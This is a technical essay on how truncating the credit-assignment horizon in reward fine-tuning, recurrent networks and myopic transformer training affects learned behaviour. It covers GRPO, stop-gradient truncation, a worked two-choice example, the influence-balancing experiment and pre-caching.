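# What truncating the credit-assignment horizon does to behaviours shaped by reward fine-tuning

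## How reward reaches the steps of a generation, and what it means to cut it short

In reward fine-tuning, a developer takes a generative model that already works, scores its outputs with a number (the reward), and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a second model that predicts which of two images people would prefer. It usually arrives only once, when the output is complete, although the output took dozens or thousands of steps to build. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the reward and training it accordingly. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the name "credit assignment" to Minsky in 1961 and note that behavioural researchers knew the problem as the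 "distal reward problem" as early as 1943.

Many training methods pass the reward back to only the last few steps of a generation, or let it fade on the way to the first. They do this because the full calculation takes too much memory, is unstable, or (some researchers argue) teaches a model to plan in ways nobody wants. The credit-assignment horizon is the number of steps back from a reward that the training signal reaches, and truncation means cutting or fading the signal beyond a chosen horizon. Truncation can still change how the model behaves in the early steps, because the same weights produce every step.

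### Tokens and denoising steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network reads the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler then draws one token and appends it to the text. An answer to a school-level mathematics problem is roughly 500 tokens long, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the competition problems of AIME 2025. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely exceed 100,000.

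A diffusion model makes an image by starting from an array of random numbers and removing noise in steps. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current array, and the sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner one. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps per image. Common samplers also add a little randomness at each step, so the next array is a random draw whose mean the network computes. A denoising step is therefore a choice in the same sense as a token, except that the options are continuous. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the next image; and the reward is zero at every step except the last.

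Both are sequential generators. A trajectory is the full series of steps that leads to one finished output. Diffusion papers count these steps down, from T at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. Counting in the order of generation, from step 1 to step n, makes it easier to treat the two kinds of generator alike.

Diffusion models and language models both use the same network at every step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which established the modern form of diffusion models, used 1,000 steps and one set of parameters for all of them, with the step number as an additional input. A language model runs the same network for its first token and its ten-thousandth, and only the preceding text differs. So a developer cannot hold the early steps fixed by freezing part of the weights.

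### One term for each step

Training raises the expected reward, J, by moving the weights, θ, along the gradient of J. The two standard ways to estimate this gradient both give a sum with one term per step.

The pathwise gradient differentiates the reward back through the generation. Write xₜ for the state after step t and r(xₙ) for the reward of the finished output. The chain rule then gives

∇r = Σₜ (∂r/∂xₙ) · (∂xₙ/∂xₙ₋₁) ⋯ (∂xₜ₊₁/∂xₜ) · (∂xₜ/∂θ)

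where the last factor counts only the effect of the weights at step t itself, with the previous state held fixed. Read from right to left, the term for step t asks how a small change in the weights would alter that step's result, how the alteration would travel through every later step, and what it would do to the reward. For the last step there is nothing to travel through. For the first step of fifty there are forty-nine matrices to multiply, and the computer must either store the inner workings of every one of those steps or compute them again. Clark and colleagues compare this to training a recurrent neural network, and they found that the full product can explode, meaning that the gradient grows so large as to be useless.

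This route needs a reward that has a derivative, and steps that vary smoothly. Tokens do not: there is no small change that carries one word into another. The policy gradient avoids the difficulty by working with probabilities. It raises the probability of sampled choices in proportion to how well they turned out:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to its choice aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in weight space that would make the choice more likely, and Ψₜ scales that gradient by how good the choice was. E is the average over trajectories the model generates.

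Schulman and colleagues list several weights that all give the correct gradient on average. One is the total reward of the trajectory. Another leaves out reward that came before the choice, since the choice cannot have caused it. One can also subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the choice. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible choices sum to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out. If the baseline is the reward expected from that state, the weight becomes the advantage, which is how much better the choice turned out than expected. This gives almost the lowest possible noise, but the expected reward is unknown, so many methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict it.

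The two estimators have different strengths. Clark and colleagues report that their pathwise method raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient methods of Black and colleagues. But Black and colleagues could use the size of the compressed image file as a reward, even though it has no usable derivative. The tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, describes differentiating the reward as faster than the policy gradient but more memory-intensive. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), which covers both estimators, notes that the pathwise one becomes very noisy when the reward is a rough function of the weights, as often happens over long series of steps.

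In every case, the update has one term per step. That term is the step's direct credit, the part of the update that comes from the step's own effect on the reward. Truncation deletes or shrinks some of these terms and keeps the rest.

### GRPO: one number for a whole answer

The policy-gradient method discussed most often for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to eliminate the critic, which is usually another network about as large as the model being trained.

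1. For one prompt, sample a group of answers from the current model (64 per question in the original experiments).
2. Score each answer. In mathematics the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Give that same advantage to every token of the answer, and take a policy-gradient step.

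If two out of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* The original method also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can move the probability of any token, and a penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

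The usual complaint is that this credit is crude. If a solution sets up the problem correctly but makes an error in its last line, the penalty falls on the good steps as well as the bad one. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the method from the policy gradient theorem and describe a "fundamental credit assignment failure". *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly objects that uniform credit directs gradient to uninformative tokens and dilutes it at the decisive ones.

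I would not call this truncation, and "failure" seems too strong if it suggests that the method trains in the wrong direction. The total reward is one of the valid weights in the policy gradient. A filler word that makes no difference to the outcome appears in good and bad answers alike, so over enough samples the updates to it cancel, while the updates to a decisive token do not. Uniform credit adds noise, which more data reduces. Bias is the gap between the average of an estimate and the true gradient, and more data does not remove it. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more pernicious because a biased method can still settle on a poor solution with unlimited samples. GRPO does depart from the pure policy gradient, since dividing by the standard deviation and by the length of each answer changes how much different prompts and answers count, but neither division favours late tokens over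 early ones within an answer. GRPO with a reward for the final answer therefore has the longest possible horizon and can serve as the untruncated case for comparison with the others.

### Four ways to shorten the horizon

Suppose rewards can arrive at any step, and a reward that arrives l steps after the choice at step t has weight w(t, l) in that choice's term of the gradient. In the true gradient, every weight is 1. Four common kinds of truncation each set the weights differently.

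| Kind of truncation | Weight w(t, l) | Direct credit of early steps when the only reward comes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the backward pass after the last K steps | 1 in the last K steps, 0 before them | None |
| Fading the reward with distance | γˡ, with γ a little below 1 | Some, but less the longer the output |
| Masking tokens or steps by position | 0 at masked positions, 1 elsewhere | None, if the mask covers them |
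| Crediting only near rewards | 1 if l is below a limit h, otherwise 0 | None, except in outputs shorter than h |

Stopping the backward pass belongs to the pathwise gradient. Clark and colleagues run all 50 denoising steps forward as usual, but place an operation called a stop-gradient before the last K, so that the derivative goes no further back. The terms for those K steps are exact and the others are missing. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, who bring many fine-tuning methods into one formula, describe the procedure in the same way: full guidance in the last K steps and zero in all the rest. The motive is often memory. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a method for video models, going from one step of backpropagation to four raised peak memory from 56 to 75 gigabytes, and the overall score from 53.16 to 55.38. The last of those steps added only 0.33, about as much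 as the score varies between runs. The paper is candid that the resulting gradient is biased and makes no claim that it matches the full one. (In recurrent networks, such a bias can be bad enough to reverse the gradient's sign.)

Fading keeps every step in the sum but multiplies a reward by γ once for each step between it and the choice. Schulman and colleagues describe this as dropping consequences much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which gives a horizon of about a thousand steps when γ = 0.999. With the same γ, the final reward for a 23,000-token answer still reaches the first token, but with a weight of about one ten-billionth. Generalized advantage estimation, which many language-model trainers use, adds a second fading factor of this kind.

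Masking is easiest with the policy gradient because its terms are already separate, so a developer can leave some out. In *DOLLAR* (2024), a study of fast video generation, the model has four denoising steps, but the policy-gradient baseline updates only the last two because memory is limited. A mask can also cover the late tokens of an answer instead of the early ones, and it can reduce a step's weight without removing it. According to Lee and colleagues, representative pathwise methods for image models put most of their weight on late steps, while the better policy-gradient methods favour early steps, in each case because the estimates are less reliable at the steps given less weight. Selecting tokens by another property, such as the model's uncertainty when generating them, does not set a horizon.

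Crediting only nearby rewards makes most sense when individual steps of a solution receive their own rewards, called process rewards. An early step then gets direct credit for what follows soon after it, but none for benefits that appear much later. Process rewards do not in themselves shorten the horizon, though. In the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from all steps that end at or after it.

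When the only reward comes at the end, three of these procedures give early steps no direct credit: stopping the backward pass, masking the early positions, and crediting only near rewards. Fading leaves early steps some credit, but it may be too small to matter. We can't yet tell from this what the early steps will do after training.

### An example with two choices

The smallest possible example is a generator that makes two choices. The early choice is A or B, and the model starts out choosing A with probability 0.65. The late choice is a or b, each with probability 0.5. The reward is 0.6 for Aa, 1.0 for Bb, and 0 for the two mismatched outputs. One can think of the early choice as the plan of a solution and the late choice as its execution. Plan B is better if the execution suits it, but the model initially favours A. The expected reward at the start is 0.325 × 0.6 + 0.175 × 1.0 = 0.37.

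In the first version, the late choice has separate parameters for the case after A and the case after B, and the early choice has its own parameter. Training that credits only the late choice teaches the model to follow A with a and B with b. It leaves the early choice unchanged because it never updates that parameter, so the expected reward ends at 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 0.74. Training with full credit also teaches the model to choose B, and the expected reward reaches 1.0. The late choice is the best available after either A or B even with truncation, so the loss of 0.26 comes entirely from the untrained early choice.

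The two choices now share a parameter θ, and increasing it raises the probabilities of both A and a. A logit is the number that a model converts into a probability. The early choice has logit θ + c and the late choice has logit θ. At the start, θ is 0 and c is about 0.62, which gives A its probability of 0.65. If p is the probability of A or a, the gradient of the log-probability of what was chosen, with respect to the logit, is 1 − p when that option occurs and −p when the alternative does. Each outcome therefore contributes its probability times its reward times the sum of the early and late factors to the gradient of expected reward.

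| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Contribution to the late term | Contribution to the early term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 0.325 | 0.6 | 0.195 × 0.5 = +0.0975 | 0.195 × 0.35 = +0.0683 |
| Ab | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ba | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bb | 0.175 | 1.0 | 0.175 × (−0.5) = −0.0875 | 0.175 × (−0.65) = −0.1138 |
| Sum | | | +0.0100 | −0.0455 |

The late term is positive because A is the more frequent plan, which currently makes a the slightly better execution on average. The early term is negative and more than four times as large, because B earns more than A (0.5 against 0.3) even with a 50/50 late choice.

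Full-credit training adds the two terms, gets −0.0355, and lowers θ. Both B and b become more likely, and training ends at a reward of 1.0. Late-only training uses only the late term, +0.01, and raises θ. This makes a more likely, as intended, but it also makes A more likely, so the early choice moves in the wrong direction even though it never receives credit. As A becomes more frequent, the expected reward for a rises relative to b, so the late term stays positive until the model always produces Aa, for a reward of 0.6. This is worse than the 0.74 that late-only training reached with separate parameters.

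During this run, the reward dips from 0.370 to about 0.367 and then climbs to 0.6, although 1.0 was achievable. The run would look like a success to a developer who watched the reward without knowing that.

Sharing parameters does not always do harm. The outcome here depends on the starting probability of A, because with these rewards the late term is positive only while the probability of A is above 0.625. If the model had started at 0.60 instead of 0.65, the late term would have been −0.01, late-only training would have lowered θ, and the run would have ended at Bb with the full reward of 1.0 instead of 40 percent less. The early choice would then have improved, again without any credit of its own.

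### Direct credit and spillover

Spillover is a change in steps that received no direct credit, caused by training other steps that use the same weights. The usual description of the policy gradient makes it easy to overlook. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with credit for each step, describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's gradient and says that a zero advantage "leaves it untouched". This is true of the token's own term in the gradient, but the token's probability can still change because the update moves weights that the token also depends on.

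For a small update, training the late steps changes the log-probability of an early choice by the inner product of the resulting weight change and the gradient of that log-probability. The early choice becomes more likely if the inner product is positive, less likely if it is negative, and stays equally likely if it is zero. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the same structure, expressing the predicted gain in reward from one ascent step as a sum over pairs of token positions. Deleting an early position's direct credit removes that position's contribution to the weight update, but keeps the pairs in which a late position's contribution affects an early one.

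Ordinary training of diffusion models, without rewards, gives some evidence of how large these cross-effects are in real networks. *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model on one range of denoising steps improved neighbouring steps but often made distant ones worse. *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (2023) offers a likely explanation, which is that the gradients of two steps align less the further apart the steps are in noise level. To reduce this interference, *Decouple-Then-Merge* (2024) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each range of steps, then merges the copies into one model. Until the merge, training on late steps cannot affect the early ones, as in the first version of the two-choice example.

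These results make it unlikely that early steps stay unchanged when only late steps are trained. They do not establish what happens under a reward, because the experiments used the ordinary denoising objective, and a step can get worse at removing noise without changing what the picture will contain. Reward training may also limit the spillover, for example through a penalty for drifting from a reference model, if that penalty covers the uncredited steps too.

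At least one result suggests that spillover can be useful with rewards, although this spillover was between prompts, not steps. Some of the prompts that Black and colleagues trained on, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had a success rate of zero at the start. If the model had trained on such a prompt alone, it would probably never have improved, because it would have had no reward to learn from. It improved because training on other prompts changed the shared weights. The same runs also made nearly all the images more cartoon-like, which nobody had directly asked for.

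We cannot predict what a truncated method will teach from the length of its horizon alone. In the two-choice example, crediting only the late choice left the early choice unchanged, made it worse, or made it better, depending on how the steps shared parameters and on what the model tended to do beforehand. Real generators have billions of shared parameters and thousands of steps, so nobody can fill in a table like the one above for them, and we have to train them to find out. Which behaviours does a method still shape when it cuts the reward off before the early steps? And do the early decisions stay as they were, or do they move towards the reward or away from it?

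## Recurrent networks: when a truncated gradient has the wrong sign

Researchers were truncating gradients in recurrent networks as early as 1990, long before anyone fine-tuned a generator on rewards. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state (a vector of numbers) from each step to the next, using the same weights at every step. It usually learns by predicting the next element, so it has an error to learn from at every step. Researchers already knew that truncation biases the gradient, but Tallec and Ollivier (2017) showed how bad the bias can be in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*. In a system of 23 units with a single trainable weight, the truncated gradient had the wrong sign and training diverged. They also gave a way to remove the bias. Later researchers have worked out when the bias is small, repeated the experiment with a slightly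 different result, and measured how much of the gradient is lost to truncation in language models.

### The term that truncation drops

The network updates its state by sₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ₊₁, sₜ, θ), where s is the state, x the input and θ the weights. At each step, a loss ℓₜ measures how far the output is from its target, and training tries to lower the sum of these losses. A loss works like a reward with the sign reversed.

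Backpropagation through time starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it computes δₜ, the response of the total loss to a small change in the state at that step:

δₜ = δₜ₊₁ · ∂F/∂s + ∂ℓₜ/∂s

gradient = Σₜ δₜ · ∂F/∂θ

The term ∂ℓₜ/∂s is the effect on the loss at step t, and δₜ₊₁ · ∂F/∂s is the effect on all later losses. Computing this second term requires keeping the whole sequence in memory and allows only one weight update per sequence.

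Truncated backpropagation through time splits the sequence into windows of L steps. At the last step of each window it drops δₜ₊₁ · ∂F/∂s, which leaves

δₜ = ∂ℓₜ/∂s whenever t is a multiple of L.

Everything else stays the same. The network still carries its state forward across the boundary, so it can use information from before the window, but the weights get no credit for storing it.

Truncation also affects the losses within a window unequally. The signal from the last loss travels back through all L steps, while the signal from the first covers only one. Aicher, Foti and Fox point out that this default scheme overweights short-term effects.

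### The influence-balancing experiment

Tallec and Ollivier set up a row of 23 units. At every step, each unit keeps half of its value and adds half the value of its right-hand neighbour. It also receives an outside signal of θ if it is one of the ten units on the left, or −θ if it is one of the thirteen on the right. Training adjusts only θ, and the loss is ½(s¹ − 1)², so the target value for the leftmost unit is 1. A signal given to unit k reaches the leftmost unit only after k steps. Tallec and Ollivier compare θ to the daily dose of a drug whose effects appear after various delays.

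The long-run effect of θ is easy to derive. In the steady state, the rightmost unit satisfies s²³ = ½s²³ − θ, so its value is −2θ. Each unit further left has its neighbour's value plus 2θ if it receives θ, or minus 2θ if it receives −θ. Adding these up along the row gives

s¹ = 2(10 − 13)θ = −6θ.

The true derivative is therefore −6, and the best setting is θ = −1/6.

A short horizon gives the estimated derivative the wrong sign. Backpropagating one loss through ten steps includes only positive influences, so the estimate is +10. It keeps rising to about +16.5 at 19 steps, because the negative influences are small at first. It becomes negative only at 41 steps, even though the signal from the farthest unit starts to arrive after 23. A training window has to be longer than 41 steps to give a negative estimate, because most losses in it are backpropagated through only part of the window.

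| Window length L | Derivative of s¹, averaged over the window's losses | Outcome in Tallec and Ollivier's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | Diverged |
| 100 | +0.6 | Diverged |
| 200 | −2.7 | Converged |

The derivatives in the table are calculated from the update rule of the 23 units; Tallec and Ollivier do not report them. The calculation weights every loss in the window equally. For windows longer than about 75 steps, the average is −6 + 658/L, so the sign changes near L = 110. In training, each loss has a weight proportional to the current error, which can move this threshold.

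That may explain a disagreement between the published runs. *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) reported that windows had to be at least 200 steps long, whatever the learning rate. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) repeated the experiment with the same ten and thirteen units but different starting values and a constant learning rate. Windows of 1 and 10 steps failed again, but a window of 100 moved θ in the right direction. The average at that length is only +0.6, so a modest change in how the losses count could flip the sign.

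It is tempting to blame divergence on a learning rate that is too high. Suppose the state has settled, and let u = θ + 1/6 be the distance from the best setting. The error s¹ − 1 is then −6u. If training uses learning rate η and an estimated derivative D, one update turns u into

(1 + 6ηD) · u.

With the true derivative of −6, the factor is 1 − 36η, and a small enough learning rate brings θ to its target. With D = +5.5, the factor is 1 + 33η, which is above 1 for every positive learning rate, so lowering η only slows θ's drift away from the target. More data would not help, because the experiment has no noise to average out.

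### Removing the bias by cutting at random

Tallec and Ollivier's remedy is to choose the cuts at random and compensate for them. At each step of the backward pass, the signal from later losses stops with probability c. If it survives, the algorithm multiplies it by 1/(1 − c). The average contribution is then

c · 0 + (1 − c) · 1/(1 − c) = 1,

as in the full calculation. Random cuts without the multiplication would still favour short-term effects, since a signal from a distant loss has to survive more chances to be cut. With the correction, all five runs of the influence-balancing experiment converged, although the windows averaged only about 16 steps.

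Randomising the cuts increases the gradient's variance. With c = 1/50, for example, a signal has about a 1 in 57 chance of travelling back 200 steps, and it is multiplied by about 57 when it does. Most updates therefore miss the distant effect, and a few contain a very large correction. To reduce the variance, Tallec and Ollivier let the probability of a cut fall as the window gets longer, so the correction factors grow as a power of the window's length rather than exponentially. Some noise remains, and in the 23-unit example the fixed window of 200 steps converged faster than the randomised method. However, that problem is deterministic, which favours the fixed window.

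Randomising the window length gave a small gain on real text. Tallec and Ollivier trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Test error was 1.43 bits per character with fixed windows of 50 steps and 1.40 with random windows of the same average length. Both are worse than published results for similar networks, which ranged from 1.38 to 1.26. Training error, however, was higher with random windows. If the truncation bias had been limiting optimisation, removing it should have lowered the training error first, so the added noise may have helped by reducing overfitting.

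Vicol and colleagues avoid the bias without differentiating through the steps. They run many copies of the system, add random changes to each copy's weights, and process the sequence in short pieces. For each piece, they multiply the loss by the sum of all the changes that copy has received so far, so an early change can get credit for a much later loss. With 1,000 copies, the method performed almost identically to exact gradients on influence balancing. This takes little compute for one weight, but the estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows.

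### When the bias is small

The 23 units were built to make truncation fail. In an ordinary network, distant effects may be weak enough to ignore, and Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, give a condition under which this is so. Let φₖ be the size of the gradient of a loss with respect to the state k steps earlier. Their assumption is that beyond some distance τ, the average of φₖ shrinks by at least a constant factor β < 1 with each further step. If the training signal goes back K steps, with K at least τ, the bias is at most

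M · E[φ_τ] · β^(K−τ) / (1 − β),

where M limits how strongly the weights can affect the state in a single step. Every extra step of horizon then multiplies the bound by β. The condition concerns the average over losses, so individual signals may grow.

Aicher and colleagues also show how bias affects convergence. Let δ be the relative bias, the size of the bias divided by the size of the true gradient. If δ stays below 1, training still approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the bound on its progress is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). A relative bias of 0.5 doubles the bound, and one of 0.9 makes it ten times larger. If δ is above 1, the theorem gives no guarantee. In influence balancing, the averages in the table correspond to relative biases of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.55, so the theorem covers only the window that converged.

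Even the 23 units eventually meet the decay condition, because each unit keeps only half its value per step. But the decay begins only after several dozen steps, and a short window cuts off the signal before then. A developer therefore needs to know when the decay begins, as well as that it happens.

To choose the truncation length K, Aicher and colleagues periodically backpropagate a sample of losses over a long window. They measure how the gradient shrinks with distance, estimate β from the farthest tenth of the window, and pick the smallest K whose estimated relative bias is below a chosen tolerance. They also backpropagate every loss at least K steps. On influence balancing, this last change would be enough to give the gradient the right sign with K = 41, if all losses again count equally.

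One of their tests required a network to read ten random symbols and then reproduce them, so that each output depended on an input ten steps earlier. The network failed to learn the task with a fixed horizon of 5 steps and learned it slowly with one of 30. The adaptive method matched or beat the best fixed horizon. It began with short horizons and lengthened them during training, while the bias of the fixed horizons rose. Until the network learned to use its memory, earlier inputs had little influence on its outputs, so truncation discarded little. Measuring the bias at the start of training would therefore have made truncation look safer than it was.

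On two collections of English text, the adaptive method was competitive with the best of five fixed horizons between 10 and 300 steps. It chose impractically long horizons when states were large and the training included no regularisation, because a few components of the gradient hardly decayed and the estimated β approached or exceeded 1. Aicher and colleagues suspect that some of these slowly decaying components had no effect on the weights and that a better measure would ignore them.

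Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, extend the analysis to networks that also restart their state at the beginning of each window. They prove that, if influence decays exponentially, the error in a step's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with the step's distance from both ends of the window. The missing past causes the error at the left end, and the missing future losses cause the error at the right end. A developer can therefore run a wide window and use only the contributions from its middle.

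### Short-horizon bias in learned learning rates

Truncation can also favour quick gains even when every gradient is exact. In meta-optimisation, an algorithm tunes the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate, by following the gradient of the loss that the run reaches. A full run may take many thousands of steps, so researchers usually measure the loss after a hundred or so and hope that the settings also suit longer runs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that settings chosen this way do not suit longer runs.

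Their simplest example is a noisy bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random bouncing along the steep directions, so the loss drops at once. It also nearly stops progress along the flat directions, but that has little effect on the loss over a few steps. A schedule that always chose the best learning rate and momentum for the next step ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed settings. A schedule chosen to minimize the loss after 250 steps ended at 4.25.

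Wu and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They tuned one schedule to minimise the loss after 100 steps and another to minimise it after 20,000. When both ran for 20,000 steps, the first gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the second. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the first network was still badly undertrained.

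Wu and colleagues computed gradients for their chosen objective without truncation, so the estimates had no bias in the sense of the previous section. But the objective covered too few steps, which corresponds to crediting only near rewards, whereas Tallec and Ollivier's windows stop the backward pass. Using a long objective does not solve the problem if the method still truncates credit. When Vicol and colleagues tuned learning rates for the loss over 5,000 steps, a method that used windows of 10 or 100 steps and discarded its earlier perturbations settled on poor learning rates, while their unbiased version found good ones.

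Truncation does harm when the near and distant effects of the same choice conflict. Martens and Grosse found in 2015 that in a bowl-shaped problem without noise, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step is optimal at every horizon, and Wu and colleagues found the same in an experiment. Wu and colleagues also prove that for plain gradient descent, this holds with noise if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. But when they removed the noise only from the lookahead steps, the learning rates became far too large and training became unstable.

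### Generators with a reward only at the end

A generator with one final reward corresponds to a recurrent network in which every loss except the last is zero. The closest tests of that case use looped transformers, language models that run the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) write out the gradient for such a model when the loss depends only on its final state. Truncation keeps only the terms for the last few loops, just as it keeps only the terms for the last few denoising steps in an image generator.

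How much this matters depends on the model. In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) measured the missing part of the gradient in nine models. In most of them, the signal shrank as it passed back through the loops. Parcae-140m, a small model run with 16 loops, lost 81% of its gradient when the calculation kept only the last loop and 42% when it kept the last four. In Ouro, the signal grew instead, and keeping two of the four loops still lost 81%. A developer therefore cannot assume that the influence of earlier loops decays.

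Discarding much of the gradient need not do much harm. When Merin fine-tuned Parcae-140m with 32 loops, training through only the last loop discarded about 80% of the gradient but lost only 22% of the benefit of training the loop. A likely reason is that the optimiser rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which mostly restores updates that are too small. This rescaling does not correct an update in the wrong direction. Merin arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and later tests did not clearly support it. The fine-tuning runs were also short, at 600 steps.

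In full pretraining, Xiong and colleagues compared eight loops with gradients through the last two against four loops with gradients through all of them, at equal compute. The four-loop models had a lower loss at all five model sizes. But if the model had to run eight loops, they estimated that truncation would be better, because the saved compute could be used for a larger model and more data.

The main difference from ordinary recurrent networks is that when the only reward comes at the end, the early steps get no direct credit. With a loss at every step, even the first step gets direct credit for its near effects, and truncation upsets the balance between those and its distant effects. With a single final reward, the truncated gradient can still have the wrong sign, as it did in the example with two choices. If only the leftmost unit's final value counted in the 23-unit system, a gradient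 through the last K steps would push θ the wrong way for every K up to 40, even though each term it kept would be correct.

Schiller and Müller describe two errors, but only the one from the missing future applies to such a generator. The generator normally runs all its steps forwards, so it has no missing past.

Random cuts would be noisier in reward fine-tuning than in a recurrent network. With 50 steps, one final reward and c = 0.1, the first step would receive a signal in about one run out of 175, multiplied by 175, and nothing in the others. In a recurrent network, nearby losses would have given it a signal in every run. Vicol and colleagues describe a partial solution for cases where a developer can score the unfinished output at every step. The final loss equals the sum of the changes in loss between steps, so each step can have its own loss without changing the total. But if the method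 then truncates, it again credits each step only with the improvements that follow soon after.

The decay bounds apply to pathwise gradients, so they do not cover a language model that samples discrete tokens. The correction for random cuts still applies, since it requires only a known probability of keeping each term. Some language-model methods drop tokens at random and use this correction to give the remaining ones more weight.

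## Transformers trained without gradients to earlier positions

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a record for every earlier position in the text, and later positions can read all of them. A recurrent network instead compresses the past into one state. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained transformers so that the loss at one token could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens. Later positions could still read the earlier records, so this resembles truncated backpropagation through time with a window of one step. The restriction ruined performance on a task designed to need early preparation, but only slightly worsened a small model's performance on ordinary text.

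### The gradient terms that disappear

At each position, the network turns the current token into a vector called the hidden state and refines it over several layers. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from relevant earlier positions. It uses two vectors computed from each earlier hidden state: a key, which determines whether the position is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to copy. A hidden state therefore helps predict the next token and also supplies information to every later position.

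Ordinary training on text gives a loss at every position. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the shared weights as used at position i. The gradient of the total loss is then:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Myopic training keeps the terms with j = i, which improve a position's own prediction, and drops those with j > i, which make its hidden state more useful to later positions. For a sequence of 64 positions, it keeps 64 of 2,080 terms. But when Wu and colleagues measured both parts at successive stages of training in Pythia-410M, a public language model, the part that myopic training keeps was always larger.

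In myopic training, later positions read a detached copy of each earlier hidden state, which has the same values but passes no gradient back. The weights that turn this copy into keys and values still receive gradients. A myopic model can therefore learn to find and use whatever earlier positions contain, but it cannot learn to put anything there for later use.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers already knew that a hidden state often contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature (a piece of information in the hidden state) at an early position only because it will help at later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the current prediction are also the most useful later, so later positions benefit from features the model computed for earlier predictions.

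Pre-caching, unlike breadcrumbs, needs the gradient terms that myopic training drops. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much the model gains from pre-caching. A small gap does not prove that the ordinary model does no pre-caching, because lower accuracy on current tokens could offset a similar gain on later ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues froze an ordinary model and trained a second network to predict only the current token, using the frozen model's past hidden states. If pre-caching greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on current tokens, the second network should predict them much better.

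### A task that needs early work

In the synthetic task, each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The target is

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0, and sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

The sine of a position's number can be useful only at later positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing each sine in the first layer, at the number's own position, and adding up the last ten in the second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

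| p | Chance that nobody ever needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues divide the losses by p to make the rows comparable. The percentages follow from the set-up. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned almost nothing about the sums. The ordinary models did well even when nine out of ten sines would never be used. Their first layer contained the sine of the current number but no earlier sines, and their second layer contained all ten earlier sines, as expected from the two-layer solution.

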